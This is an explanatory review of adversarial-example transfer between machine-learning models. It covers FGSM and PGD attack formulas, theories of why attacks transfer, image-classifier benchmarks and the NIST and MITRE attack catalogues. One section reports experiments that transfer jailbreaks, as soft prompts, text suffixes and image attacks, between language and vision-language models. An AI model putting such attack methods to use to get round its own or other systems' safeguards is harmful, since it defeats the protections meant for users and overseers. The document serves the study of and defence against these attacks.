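# Whether attacks on AI models transfer across model types, and how the NIST and MITRE catalogues record them

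## What transfer means and what an attack catalogue is

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. The subject is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers used in spam filters.

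An attack transfers when it also works on a model other than the one the attacker used to develop it. A company that keeps its model secret and offers it only through a web service denies attackers the inside information that the strongest attacks need. If attacks transfer readily, this secrecy provides little protection, because an attacker can develop the attack on another model and send the company only the finished input. Transfer can also help defenders, because a security team can learn about its own system by studying an attack that transfers from someone else's.

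### Two senses of the word

Suppose someone alters the panda photograph until one company's classifier calls it a gibbon, then uploads the same file to a second company's classifier. If the second model also misclassifies it, this is input transfer, in which an input altered to fool one model also fools another. The model the attacker uses to make the altered input is the source model, and the one the attacker then tries it on is the target model.

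Method transfer means rebuilding an attack method for a kind of data it was not designed for. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of FENCE, a framework that adapts the gradient-based search used on images to data with strict internal rules, such as network traffic records, where the average packet size has to agree with the counts of bytes and packets. Its developers used it against detectors of malicious web domains and malicious traffic. These detectors do not take images as input, so only the idea transferred, and people had to do new engineering to apply it.

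Much writing confuses transfer between models with transfer between tasks or domains. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), a survey, defines adversarial transfer as the effect of one model's altered inputs on another model, "typically across tasks or domains", although most of the classic experiments keep the task and the kind of data fixed. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses "cross-domain" for altered images that carry over between different kinds of image, but a reader could easily take it to mean transfer from images to malware. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) point out in a footnote to *Transferability in Machine Learning* that neither sense has much to do with knowledge transfer, the reuse of what one model has learned in training another.

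Input transfer and method transfer require different evidence. To measure input transfer, an experimenter runs the same altered files through a second model and counts the errors. Method transfer doesn't reuse the altered files, so the evidence for it is a new attack, built with the same method, that succeeds on the new data. Such a result shows that skilled attackers can adapt the method, but it doesn't show that an existing attack on image classifiers will work on a malware detector.

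### What the attacker knows and does

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its parameters, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. White-box access is rare outside the laboratory, and researchers study it mainly to test how a system holds up in the worst case.

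A black-box attacker can work around the missing knowledge with a surrogate, a source model trained or chosen to stand in for the target. (Some papers call the surrogate a "substitute" and the target a "victim".) According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data depends partly on luck, while one who trains it to imitate the target's answers can improve the odds with more effort, because the attack transfers better as the imitation improves.

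These are all forms of evasion, an attack on a trained model through its inputs. Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) notes that evading a malware detector usually means causing a false negative, in which a malicious program passes as harmless. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The two are the same when there are only two possible answers, as in most malware detection.

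The simplest widely used recipe for an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and changes the input so as to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input written as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and x′ is the altered version. The correct label is y, the model's parameters are θ, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). ε sets the size of the change, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same small amount. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about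 the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here t is the step number and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. After every step, the projection Π moves the result back into the set of permitted inputs, most often those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The search commonly begins at a random point in that set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the search 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better. They acknowledged that isolated stronger examples could still exist, but PGD became the usual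 benchmark, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard one.

Both formulas contain θ, which a black-box attacker does not have. The attacker can instead compute either formula on a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers.

### How to count a success

The usual measure of transfer is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker intended. Papers calculate it with different denominators. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide by all the adversarial examples they made. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" that counts only examples that had already fooled the source model. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 500 of them fool the source, and 200 of those 500, and no others, fool the target. The first measure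 gives 20% and the second 40%.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the target's answer differs from the true label, so an image that the target would have got wrong anyway counts as a success unless the experimenter removes it beforehand. Papernot and colleagues avoid this problem by defining transfer as a change in the target's answer between the original and the altered input. In one of their experiments, they also tuned the attacks until nearly every altered image fooled its source, so dividing by all altered images gives almost the same rate as dividing only by those that fooled the source. Success rates from different papers are comparable only after checking how each paper defines success and which images it counts.

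### From near to far

Attacks can transfer between models that differ a little or a lot, and the smallest difference is between models with the same design but different training. Papernot and colleagues split 50,000 images of handwritten digits into five separate sets, trained one model of each type on each set, and altered 10,000 digits to fool each model. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, was the most vulnerable. Its models misread more than 94% of the digits altered to fool other logistic regression models. Among the neural networks, the lowest rate was 49%.

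Attacks transfer less readily to a model with a different design. Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 images using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. Ten small FGSM steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%, and ViT on 7.5%. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but VGG-16 on 54.6%. An attack that is stronger on the source can therefore be weaker on the target, so a white-box score is a poor guide to transfer. Later methods narrow the gap between source and target by preventing the altered image from fitting the source model too closely.

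The two models may not even learn in the same way. A decision tree classifies by a chain of threshold tests and has no gradient, yet the tree that Papernot and colleagues trained misread 87.42% of the digits they had altered to fool a logistic regression model. Their neural network misread far fewer, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the type of source model. Some of these rates are not directly comparable, because the attack on decision trees changed the images far less than the other attacks did, by 1.05% on average against 11.5% for most of them. Low error rates for examples made against trees may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack.

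Papernot and colleagues also limited their general claim to models that perform the same task. A photograph is a valid input both for a classifier, which names what it shows, and for an object detector, which locates things in it, so an attacker can at least try the same file on both. The 2025 survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* lists this cross-task transfer separately from transfer between designs and between training datasets. Gu and colleagues describe altered images that transferred between classification, detection and segmentation, which labels an image pixel by pixel.

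Real attackers often face more than one of these gaps at once. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of faked images, tests four cases: the attacker and defender share both training data and design, only the data, only the design, or neither. The last case is closest to that of an outsider who knows little about the target.

In the final step, to a different kind of data, the input itself cannot transfer. A picture is not a valid program file, so a malware detector cannot misclassify it in the relevant sense. The numerical changes inside the picture do not transfer either, because image pixels can be changed freely in tiny amounts and the contents of a program cannot. Vassilev and colleagues cite two research teams who found that attacks from such continuous data produce infeasible examples when applied directly to data with strict constraints. Security researchers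 therefore distinguish feature space, the numbers that a detector computes from a file or traffic flow, from problem space, the working file or traffic itself. A change that succeeds on the numbers is useless if no working program corresponds to it. Only the attack method can transfer to a new kind of data, and only after someone has rebuilt it to respect the new constraints.

### What a shared catalogue is for

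If attack methods transfer between kinds of data, people who defend different systems have reason to share what they learn, and an attack catalogue gives them a way to do so. Each entry gives an attack a name, a definition and usually an identifier, and links it to defences. The two main examples are the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose 2025 edition is by Vassilev and colleagues, and ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the non-profit organisation MITRE. The NIST taxonomy lists evasion as NISTAML.022, whatever a company or research field calls it. Cisco, the networking company, says the 2025 edition gained its index partly so that outsiders could refer to techniques more easily. The stated aim is a common language, and NIST (2026) repeated it on 9 November when it released a draft successor, which is open for comment until 18 December.

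In principle, a bank's fraud team that suffers an evasion attack would report it under the shared identifier. A team that runs a malware detector could then look up the same entry, recognise that its own system is exposed, and find defences to consider before anyone attacks it. For that to work, the entry has to be general enough to cover both systems and specific enough to act on, and both the attack and the defence have to transfer. Vassilev and colleagues describe their classification of attacks on predictive models as "independent of the modality of the data", where modality means the kind of data. That is a sensible way to organise entries, but a common label does not establish that a defence built for images will protect network traffic.

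### What different evidence can establish

Theory can identify conditions under which attacks must transfer or cannot transfer, but real models may not meet those conditions. Laboratory experiments measure how often attacks transfer when the source model, the target model and the permitted change to the input are all known. But the experimenter chooses these conditions, and a high transfer rate on small images of digits may not hold for a modern commercial model. Public competitions attract attackers who have their own ideas and an incentive to succeed, often against models they cannot inspect, but the rules limit their options and the scoring influences which attacks they try.

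Tests of production systems can show whether an attack gets past the filters and human checks around a model. Reports of real attacks add evidence of what criminals do in practice, but they rarely include the number of failed attempts, so they cannot support a success rate. An audit can show which attacks a catalogue covers, and a survey can show whether practitioners use it. It is much harder to establish whether a catalogue has prevented any attacks, since that would require a comparison with defenders who worked without one.

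## Theory of why attacks transfer

An altered input can fool a model the attacker has never seen only if that model and the source model respond similarly to the change. Theories of transfer differ on what this similarity is and where it comes from. All of them concern input transfer, and the simplest case involves only two linear models.

### A worked example

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and picks one of two answers depending on whether the score passes a threshold. Suppose model A has 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker wants a higher score. The attacker adds 0.05 to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts 0.05 from every feature with a negative one, which is an FGSM step with ε = 0.05. Each change raises the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so all 100 together raise it by 0.5. Changes of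 the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, with a typical effect of 0.05.

Model B has weights of the same size, but their signs match A's on only 80 features. On the same altered input, 80 features push B's score up and 20 push it down, so the score rises by (80 − 20) × 0.005 = 0.3. If the signs matched on 50 features, B's score would not change, and with fewer matches it would fall.

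A rise of 0.3 changes B's answer only if it lifts the score past B's threshold. The attack succeeds if the original input scored 0.2 below the threshold, but fails if it scored 0.4 below.

### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Neural networks are not linear, but a small enough change affects them almost as if they were, with the gradient in place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, build their theory on this approximation. If an attacker computes a change δ on a surrogate, the target's loss L on the altered input is roughly

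L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

Suppose the attacker may make any change of total length ε, meaning the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes. The best choice on the surrogate points along the surrogate's own gradient, ∇L̂. Substituting it gives the rise in the target's loss:

ΔL ≈ ε · S · R, with S = ‖∇L‖ and R = (∇L̂ · ∇L) / (‖∇L̂‖ ‖∇L‖)

S is the length of the target's gradient, and it limits the damage that any small attack can do, whatever the surrogate. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, as in a white-box attack, so R is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. For models A and B, R is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, which matches the ratio of 0.3 to 0.5. (For a sign step the rise is ε · sign(∇L̂) · ∇L, which gives the same fraction here because all the weights have the same size.)

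Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, V, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point across copies trained on different samples from the same source. If V is large, the attacker's search may settle on a peak in the loss that exists only in the attacker's copy. This could be one reason that ten small FGSM steps transferred less well to VGG-16 than a single step did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

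All three quantities are linked to complexity, a model's capacity to fit its training data. More complex models tend to have larger gradients and a more variable loss. The theory therefore predicts that complex models make easy targets and that simple models make good surrogates.

Demontis and colleagues tested this by training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s, using a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model. Over ten repetitions, the complex version was easier to attack and the simple version made a better surrogate, for all five types of model that have usable gradients. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. The comparison holds only within one type of model, because gradient sizes in different types, such as neural networks and logistic regression models, are not on a common scale.

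They then repeated the test on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps, each described by yes-or-no features such as the permissions it requests. The attack could add up to 30 of 5,000 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps, but it could not remove any, to avoid breaking the malware. It succeeded if the detector, set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps, classified the malware as legitimate. The main findings held, which is some evidence that the theory is not specific to images, although the attack changed the apps' recorded features rather than the apps themselves.

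Attacks from most other models easily fooled random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, on the digit dataset but did so much less often on the app dataset. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to what the attacker was allowed to change. The digit attack altered nearly every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross a threshold somewhere in each tree. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The app attack altered only a few features and did not affect most of the trees.

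Researchers still use the gradient cosine, but it has limits. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) applies it to image classifiers and finds that those built to resist attack have gradients close to zero at many pixels. Its method for comparing such models therefore emphasises whether an attacker could exploit a pixel rather than the exact size of the gradient there.

### Shared adversarial directions

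An attacker usually has directions other than the gradient to choose from. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) count how many mutually perpendicular changes to an input would each fool a model, and how many of those also fool another.

Suppose an attack succeeds if it achieves at least a fraction α of the largest possible increase in loss. If k perpendicular directions each achieve this, then kα² ≤ 1, because the squares of their fractions can sum to at most 1. The maximum number of such directions is therefore 1/α², rounded down, provided the input has at least that many features. An attacker who needs only a fifth of the largest increase can choose from 25 perpendicular directions. The more such directions two models each have, the more likely the two sets are to overlap.

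On two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image that fooled the source, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the source's directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. On convolutional networks, they found about 15 directions that fooled the source, and only 2 of these also fooled the target, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

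This overlap suggests that the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the answer changes, are in nearly the same places. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an input must move in a given direction to reach each model's boundary, then took the difference between the two distances. Along the attack direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the distance to a second network's boundary differed by 0.32. After adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples as a defence), the difference grew to 0.63. The attacks moved inputs by 5, far enough to cross both boundaries with or without adversarial training. The exception was the support vector machine, a type of classifier that seeks the widest margin between classes. Its attack directions led to much larger differences between boundaries.

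One attack by Tramèr and colleagues needs no source model. It shifts every input in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, this cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%. They prove that the shift will fool a model with non-zero probability if the model's internal features roughly preserve the direction between the class averages, a condition the convolutional network did not meet.

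Researchers also constructed a case in which transfer fails. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then added a signal to two central pixels, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to identify the digit. Both models remained easy to attack, but attacks on one did not work on the other. Two accurate but vulnerable models may therefore have different weaknesses if they have learned to rely on different features.

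### Shared fragile features

Usually, though, models trained on similar data do learn to rely on the same things. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these include patterns that predict the correct label well but that a tiny change can reverse. For a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, with an average of zero over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

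E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E means the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but fails the second is useful and non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't prevent a model from relying on such features. If two models learn the same ones, an input change that reverses them will cause errors in both.

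In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. They altered each training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. Every image in the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the model scored 63.3% when they chose the wrong classes at random. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

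The random version does not rule out that the model learned from robust features, which the changes might also have altered slightly. A stricter version always moved a given class to the same wrong class, so a model that relied on the visible content would answer incorrectly on the test. The model still scored 43.7%, which it could have achieved only by learning from the fragile patterns.

The theory predicts that an architecture that learns these patterns easily will also be vulnerable to attacks made on the model that supplied them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the stricter dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored higher on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally instead. This result supports the prediction, but five architectures are too few to establish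 a formula.

Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment, and their models scored 62.0% and 33.4%. They then repeated Preetum Nakkiran's 2019 test, in which the attack avoids changes that would transfer to retrained copies of the same network. Models trained on these examples scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. The changes had fooled one network without altering any pattern that another network could learn from.

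Crawford and colleagues call such cases bugs. They estimated how common bugs are by measuring how far each successful attack moved the combined answer of four retrained copies of the model. When each pixel could change by at most 3/255 of its range, 39.6% of the successful attacks on a ResNet-50 had little effect on the copies, by the loosest of the study's three cut-offs. When the limit was 8/255, the share was 0.2%. This suggests that attacks limited to very faint changes often exploit a quirk of one model, while attacks allowed larger changes tend to exploit weaknesses that other models share.

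*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transferred more widely than those computed on ordinary ones. One might expect the opposite, because adversarial training discourages a model from relying on fragile features. The paper's explanation is that this training leads models towards similar internal features, so protecting each model separately may leave them with more weaknesses in common.

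A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so a change aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence from toy models and a ResNet18 that this overlap is one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to transfer. In small artificial networks, 5% of attacks transferred when the training data allowed each network to arrange its features differently. The rate was 33% when correlations in the data partly fixed the arrangement and 98% when they fixed it almost completely.

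Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two of their networks have the same best attack directions on the input if one network's internal arrangement is a rotation of the other's. Two networks can therefore look quite different inside without this affecting attacks made through the input.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

That rotation matters a great deal if the attacker alters the internal representation itself, the list of numbers that a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for two networks that compute exactly the same function by different internal means. The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and then computes a score with weights w:

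f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network transforms the representation by an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so its score is

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

This equality holds for every input, including an altered input x + δ, so any attack on the input has exactly the same effect on both networks.

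Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector d to the representation instead. The first network's score changes by w · d. The second network's score changes by (Qᵀw) · d, which equals wᵀQd. The two effects are equal for every possible d only if

wᵀQ = wᵀ

The transformation must leave the weights unchanged. An arbitrary Q will not do so, although a particular d may happen to have the same effect on both networks.

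To find out how much of the effect typically survives, let Q be a random rotation or reflection that is equally likely to have any orientation, and limit d to length ε. The most damaging choice for the first network points along w, so d = εw/‖w‖, and it changes the score by ε‖w‖. The same d changes the second network's score by ε wᵀQw/‖w‖. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio, where u is w scaled to length 1:

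τ = wᵀQw/‖w‖² = u · (Qu)

Because Q is equally likely to have any orientation, Qu is equally likely to be any vector of length 1. The ratio τ therefore has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. One way to draw such a vector is to take H independent standard normal numbers Z₁, …, Z_H and divide each by ‖Z‖, the length of the vector they form, so τ is distributed as Z₁/‖Z‖.

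This distribution is symmetric around zero, so the attack is as likely to push the second network away from the error as towards it. It is also continuous for H ≥ 2, so the chance of exactly equal harm is zero. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the variance of τ is 1/H. For its average size, note that the length of Z is independent of its direction, and so the average of |Z₁| is the average of |τ| times the average of ‖Z‖. The average of |Z₁| is √(2/π), and that of ‖Z‖ is close to √H, which gives

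E|τ| = Γ(H/2) / (√π · Γ((H+1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πH))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. At H = 4,096, the width of several language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average is about 1.2%.

A large ratio is rarer still. For |τ| to reach some level t, Z₁² must be at least t²/(1 − t²) times the sum of the other squares. Applying the standard bound on the tail of a normal distribution, and averaging over that sum, gives

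P(|τ| ≥ t) ≤ 2(1 − t²)^((H−1)/2) ≤ 2 exp(−(H−1)t²/2)

At H = 4,096, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is below three in a billion. This tail probability falls exponentially with H, but the average harm falls only as 1/√H, so quadrupling the network's width halves it. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe the magnitude of the harm as falling exponentially.

### Experiments on the distinction

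Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why teams led by Rylan Schaeffer and Javier Rando failed in 2024 to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Gupta's team began by training ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR10. The classifiers differed only in their random starting point and reached about 95% accuracy. The team then looked for a single change that would make the classifiers assign all 20 images from one class to the same chosen wrong class. They computed the change on one, three, five or seven of the classifiers and applied it either to the pixels or to an internal layer.

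Attacks on the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to make them. Attacks on internal layers worked on the networks used to make them but mostly failed on others. They occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the representations may not have diverged much. Neither larger changes nor more source networks improved transfer. These networks are not exact rotations of one another, so the result extends the proof's prediction to a more realistic case, though only for a single architecture and dataset.

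For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, sequences of learned vectors that enter the model directly and need not correspond to any words. They tested eight models in three groups, each sharing one internal width, because a vector made for one width does not fit another. They optimised a soft prompt of 80 vectors on each model and tried it on the others in its group, repeating this with five random seeds. Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers for harmful helpfulness from 1 to 5. The prompts were overwhelmingly ineffective on other models. They were also unreliable on their source models, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits what this test can establish. They cited earlier work on different models for the comparison with text attacks, so this experiment had no matched control.

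The third experiment used 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic research collection. The attack was a text suffix. Each suffix was optimised on two models and tested on the other 14 without any image. A single suffix's success rate on held-out harmful requests could range from 0% to 100% across those 14 models. Transfer looked stronger when the source and target shared the same underlying language model, while the image-processing part made little difference.

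Gupta and colleagues explain the earlier failures by treating images as closer to representations than to inputs. In these models, a projector converts each image into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text, and projectors differ between models. But an image is also an input to the whole system, so if two systems computed the same function of images and text, the proof would guarantee that image attacks transfer between them. The failures therefore imply that the systems respond differently to altered images, plausibly because their projectors differ.

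Attacks on representations did transfer when the representations were already aligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models in all. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the copies tested, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. The average cosine similarity between two copies' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

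They also measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which was above 0.99 for the related copies but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. Attacks can therefore fail to transfer even when CKA is high. This is unsurprising given the proof, because rotating all of a model's representations together defeats the attack but does not change the relationships among them, which CKA compares.

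The same held for vision-language models. The attack transferred to other models when it altered the projector's output vectors and so bypassed the projector. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) applies the condition to models of networks such as social or citation graphs. These models are designed to map data from different fields into one shared representation, which creates the alignment an attacker needs.

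### Why theory does not give a rate

Perfect transfer is guaranteed only when two models compute the same function, and no two independently trained models do. High accuracy on ordinary data is not enough for the guarantee, as the digits with two added pixels show. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and that their similarity measures are heuristics with no proven link to transfer.

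Gradient alignment applies to models that differ, but it measures how much the loss moves, not what share of inputs change class. With R = 0.6, the attack on model B fools it on every input that scores less than 0.3 below the threshold and on none that score further below. The success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many inputs fall within that 0.3 range. An outside attacker cannot calculate R because it requires the target's gradient.

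Some results constrain how often attacks transfer. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) builds on an upper limit on the transfer rate that researchers derived in 2021. The limit depends on how similar the two models' gradients are, how large those gradients are and how smooth the loss is. It applies only to small changes to the input, and the actual rate can be anywhere below it.

The transfer rate between two models also varies with the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on the same set of detectors. One attack's success depended more on whether the source and target shared a basic architecture, while the other's depended more on whether they shared pretraining and training data.

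## Experiments with images

Researchers first observed input transfer in image classifiers and have measured it most often there. The rates they report range from zero to almost 100%, depending on the models, the attacker's goal and how the researchers count transfers.

### From digits to photographs

According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to report that attacks transfer between models. The researchers trained six models on handwritten digits: three linear classifiers, two small neural networks and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. For each model, they altered the training images until it misread all of them, then tested the other five models on the altered images. Those models misread between 2% and 87.1% of the images.

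Some of those errors have nothing to do with transfer. One linear classifier, which training had constrained very heavily, misread 21.2% of the unaltered images. Its error rate on images made against four of the other models was 21.1% to 24.8%, so the alterations added few or no errors. The two small networks give a cleaner test because they made no errors on the unaltered images, and they show modest but real transfer. Images made against the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and images made against the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise stronger than the adversarial changes fooled neither network.

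Images made against the heavily constrained classifier fooled the two networks much more often, 47% and 48.1% of the time. This fits the later theory that simple models make good surrogates, but these images were also more than twice as distorted as those made against the networks themselves, so the experiment cannot show which factor explains the result. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a relatively large share of altered images fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, which ruled out the idea that the models had simply memorised the same examples.

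In 2016 Papernot and colleagues extended the test to other learning methods, such as decision trees, and found that transfer rates varied widely between pairs of methods. The same year, a team led by Yanpei Liu tested classifiers of ordinary photographs instead of digits. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, transferred easily, but attackers could rarely make a second model give a particular wrong label. Liu's team also introduced the ensemble attack, which alters one image to fool several source models at once.

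In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues re-ran the ensemble attack from Liu's team on newer models. Four vision transformers misclassified between 32.2% and 67.5% of 1,000 images made against four convolutional networks. Attacks aimed at a chosen label succeeded at most 0.9% of the time on the same transformers. Liu's team had described the same difference between untargeted and targeted attacks ten years earlier.

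### A hundred attacks under the same conditions

Researchers studying transfer usually choose which models to test and which other attacks to compare with, which makes it hard to tell whether a new attack is an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore re-tested more than a hundred published attacks on the same 1,000 images. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 16/255 of its range. The targets were eight ordinary classifiers (four convolutional networks and four transformers) and five classifiers with defences.

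The table gives the share of all 1,000 images that each target misclassified after an attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The first attack is FGSM repeated in small steps, and the others are refinements of it.

| Attack | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
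| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The basic attack fools VGG-16 almost five times as often as ViT, but OPS fools both at nearly the same rate. Much of the protection that a different architecture seemed to offer therefore came from the weakness of the attacks. The stronger attacks need more computation, because many of them repeat the calculation over many modified copies of each image, and Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report the amount used.

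Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after VMI-FGSM had a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3%, lower than the 38.3% of the older MI-FGSM. Some papers had omitted the strongest earlier attack of the same kind from their comparisons. Others had compared image-transforming attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are generally weaker. Several had also measured success on images held in memory at a higher precision than an ordinary image file can store, so an attacker who saved and sent the file might succeed less often.

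The benchmark's own averages can also mislead because they include the source model. A targeted attack called SU averages 10.8% success, but that includes 100% on ResNet-50, the source model. Its average across the other twelve models is 3.4%.

Its figures for defended models also overstate transfer. Even the weakest untargeted attacks score about 40% against the adversarially trained classifier, and most of the stronger ones score only slightly more. Any wrong answer counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so the most likely explanation is that this classifier gets about 40% of the images wrong without any attack. The targeted results support this. Nearly all targeted attacks succeeded against it on 0.3% of images or fewer, and a model's ordinary mistakes will seldom match the label the attacker chose. The exception was OPS, which succeeded on 45.2%.

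The finding from 2016 was correct for the attacks of its time, but chosen errors are no longer rare against undefended models. An attack called L2T, again made on ResNet-50 alone, produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 84.3% for Swin and 41.5% for ViT. A different attack, Everywhere, is named as the best of this group in the review's text, but L2T has the higher figure on all seven undefended targets.

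### Transformers as source and as target

All the attacks in the table start from a convolutional network. Transfer from a transformer to a convolutional network tends to be easier. In the benchmark, the ten attacks designed for transformers and made on ViT or a version of it had a median success rate of about 50% on ResNet-50. The 17 comparable attacks made on convolutional networks had a median of about 26% on ViT. The comparison is rough because the two groups use different methods.

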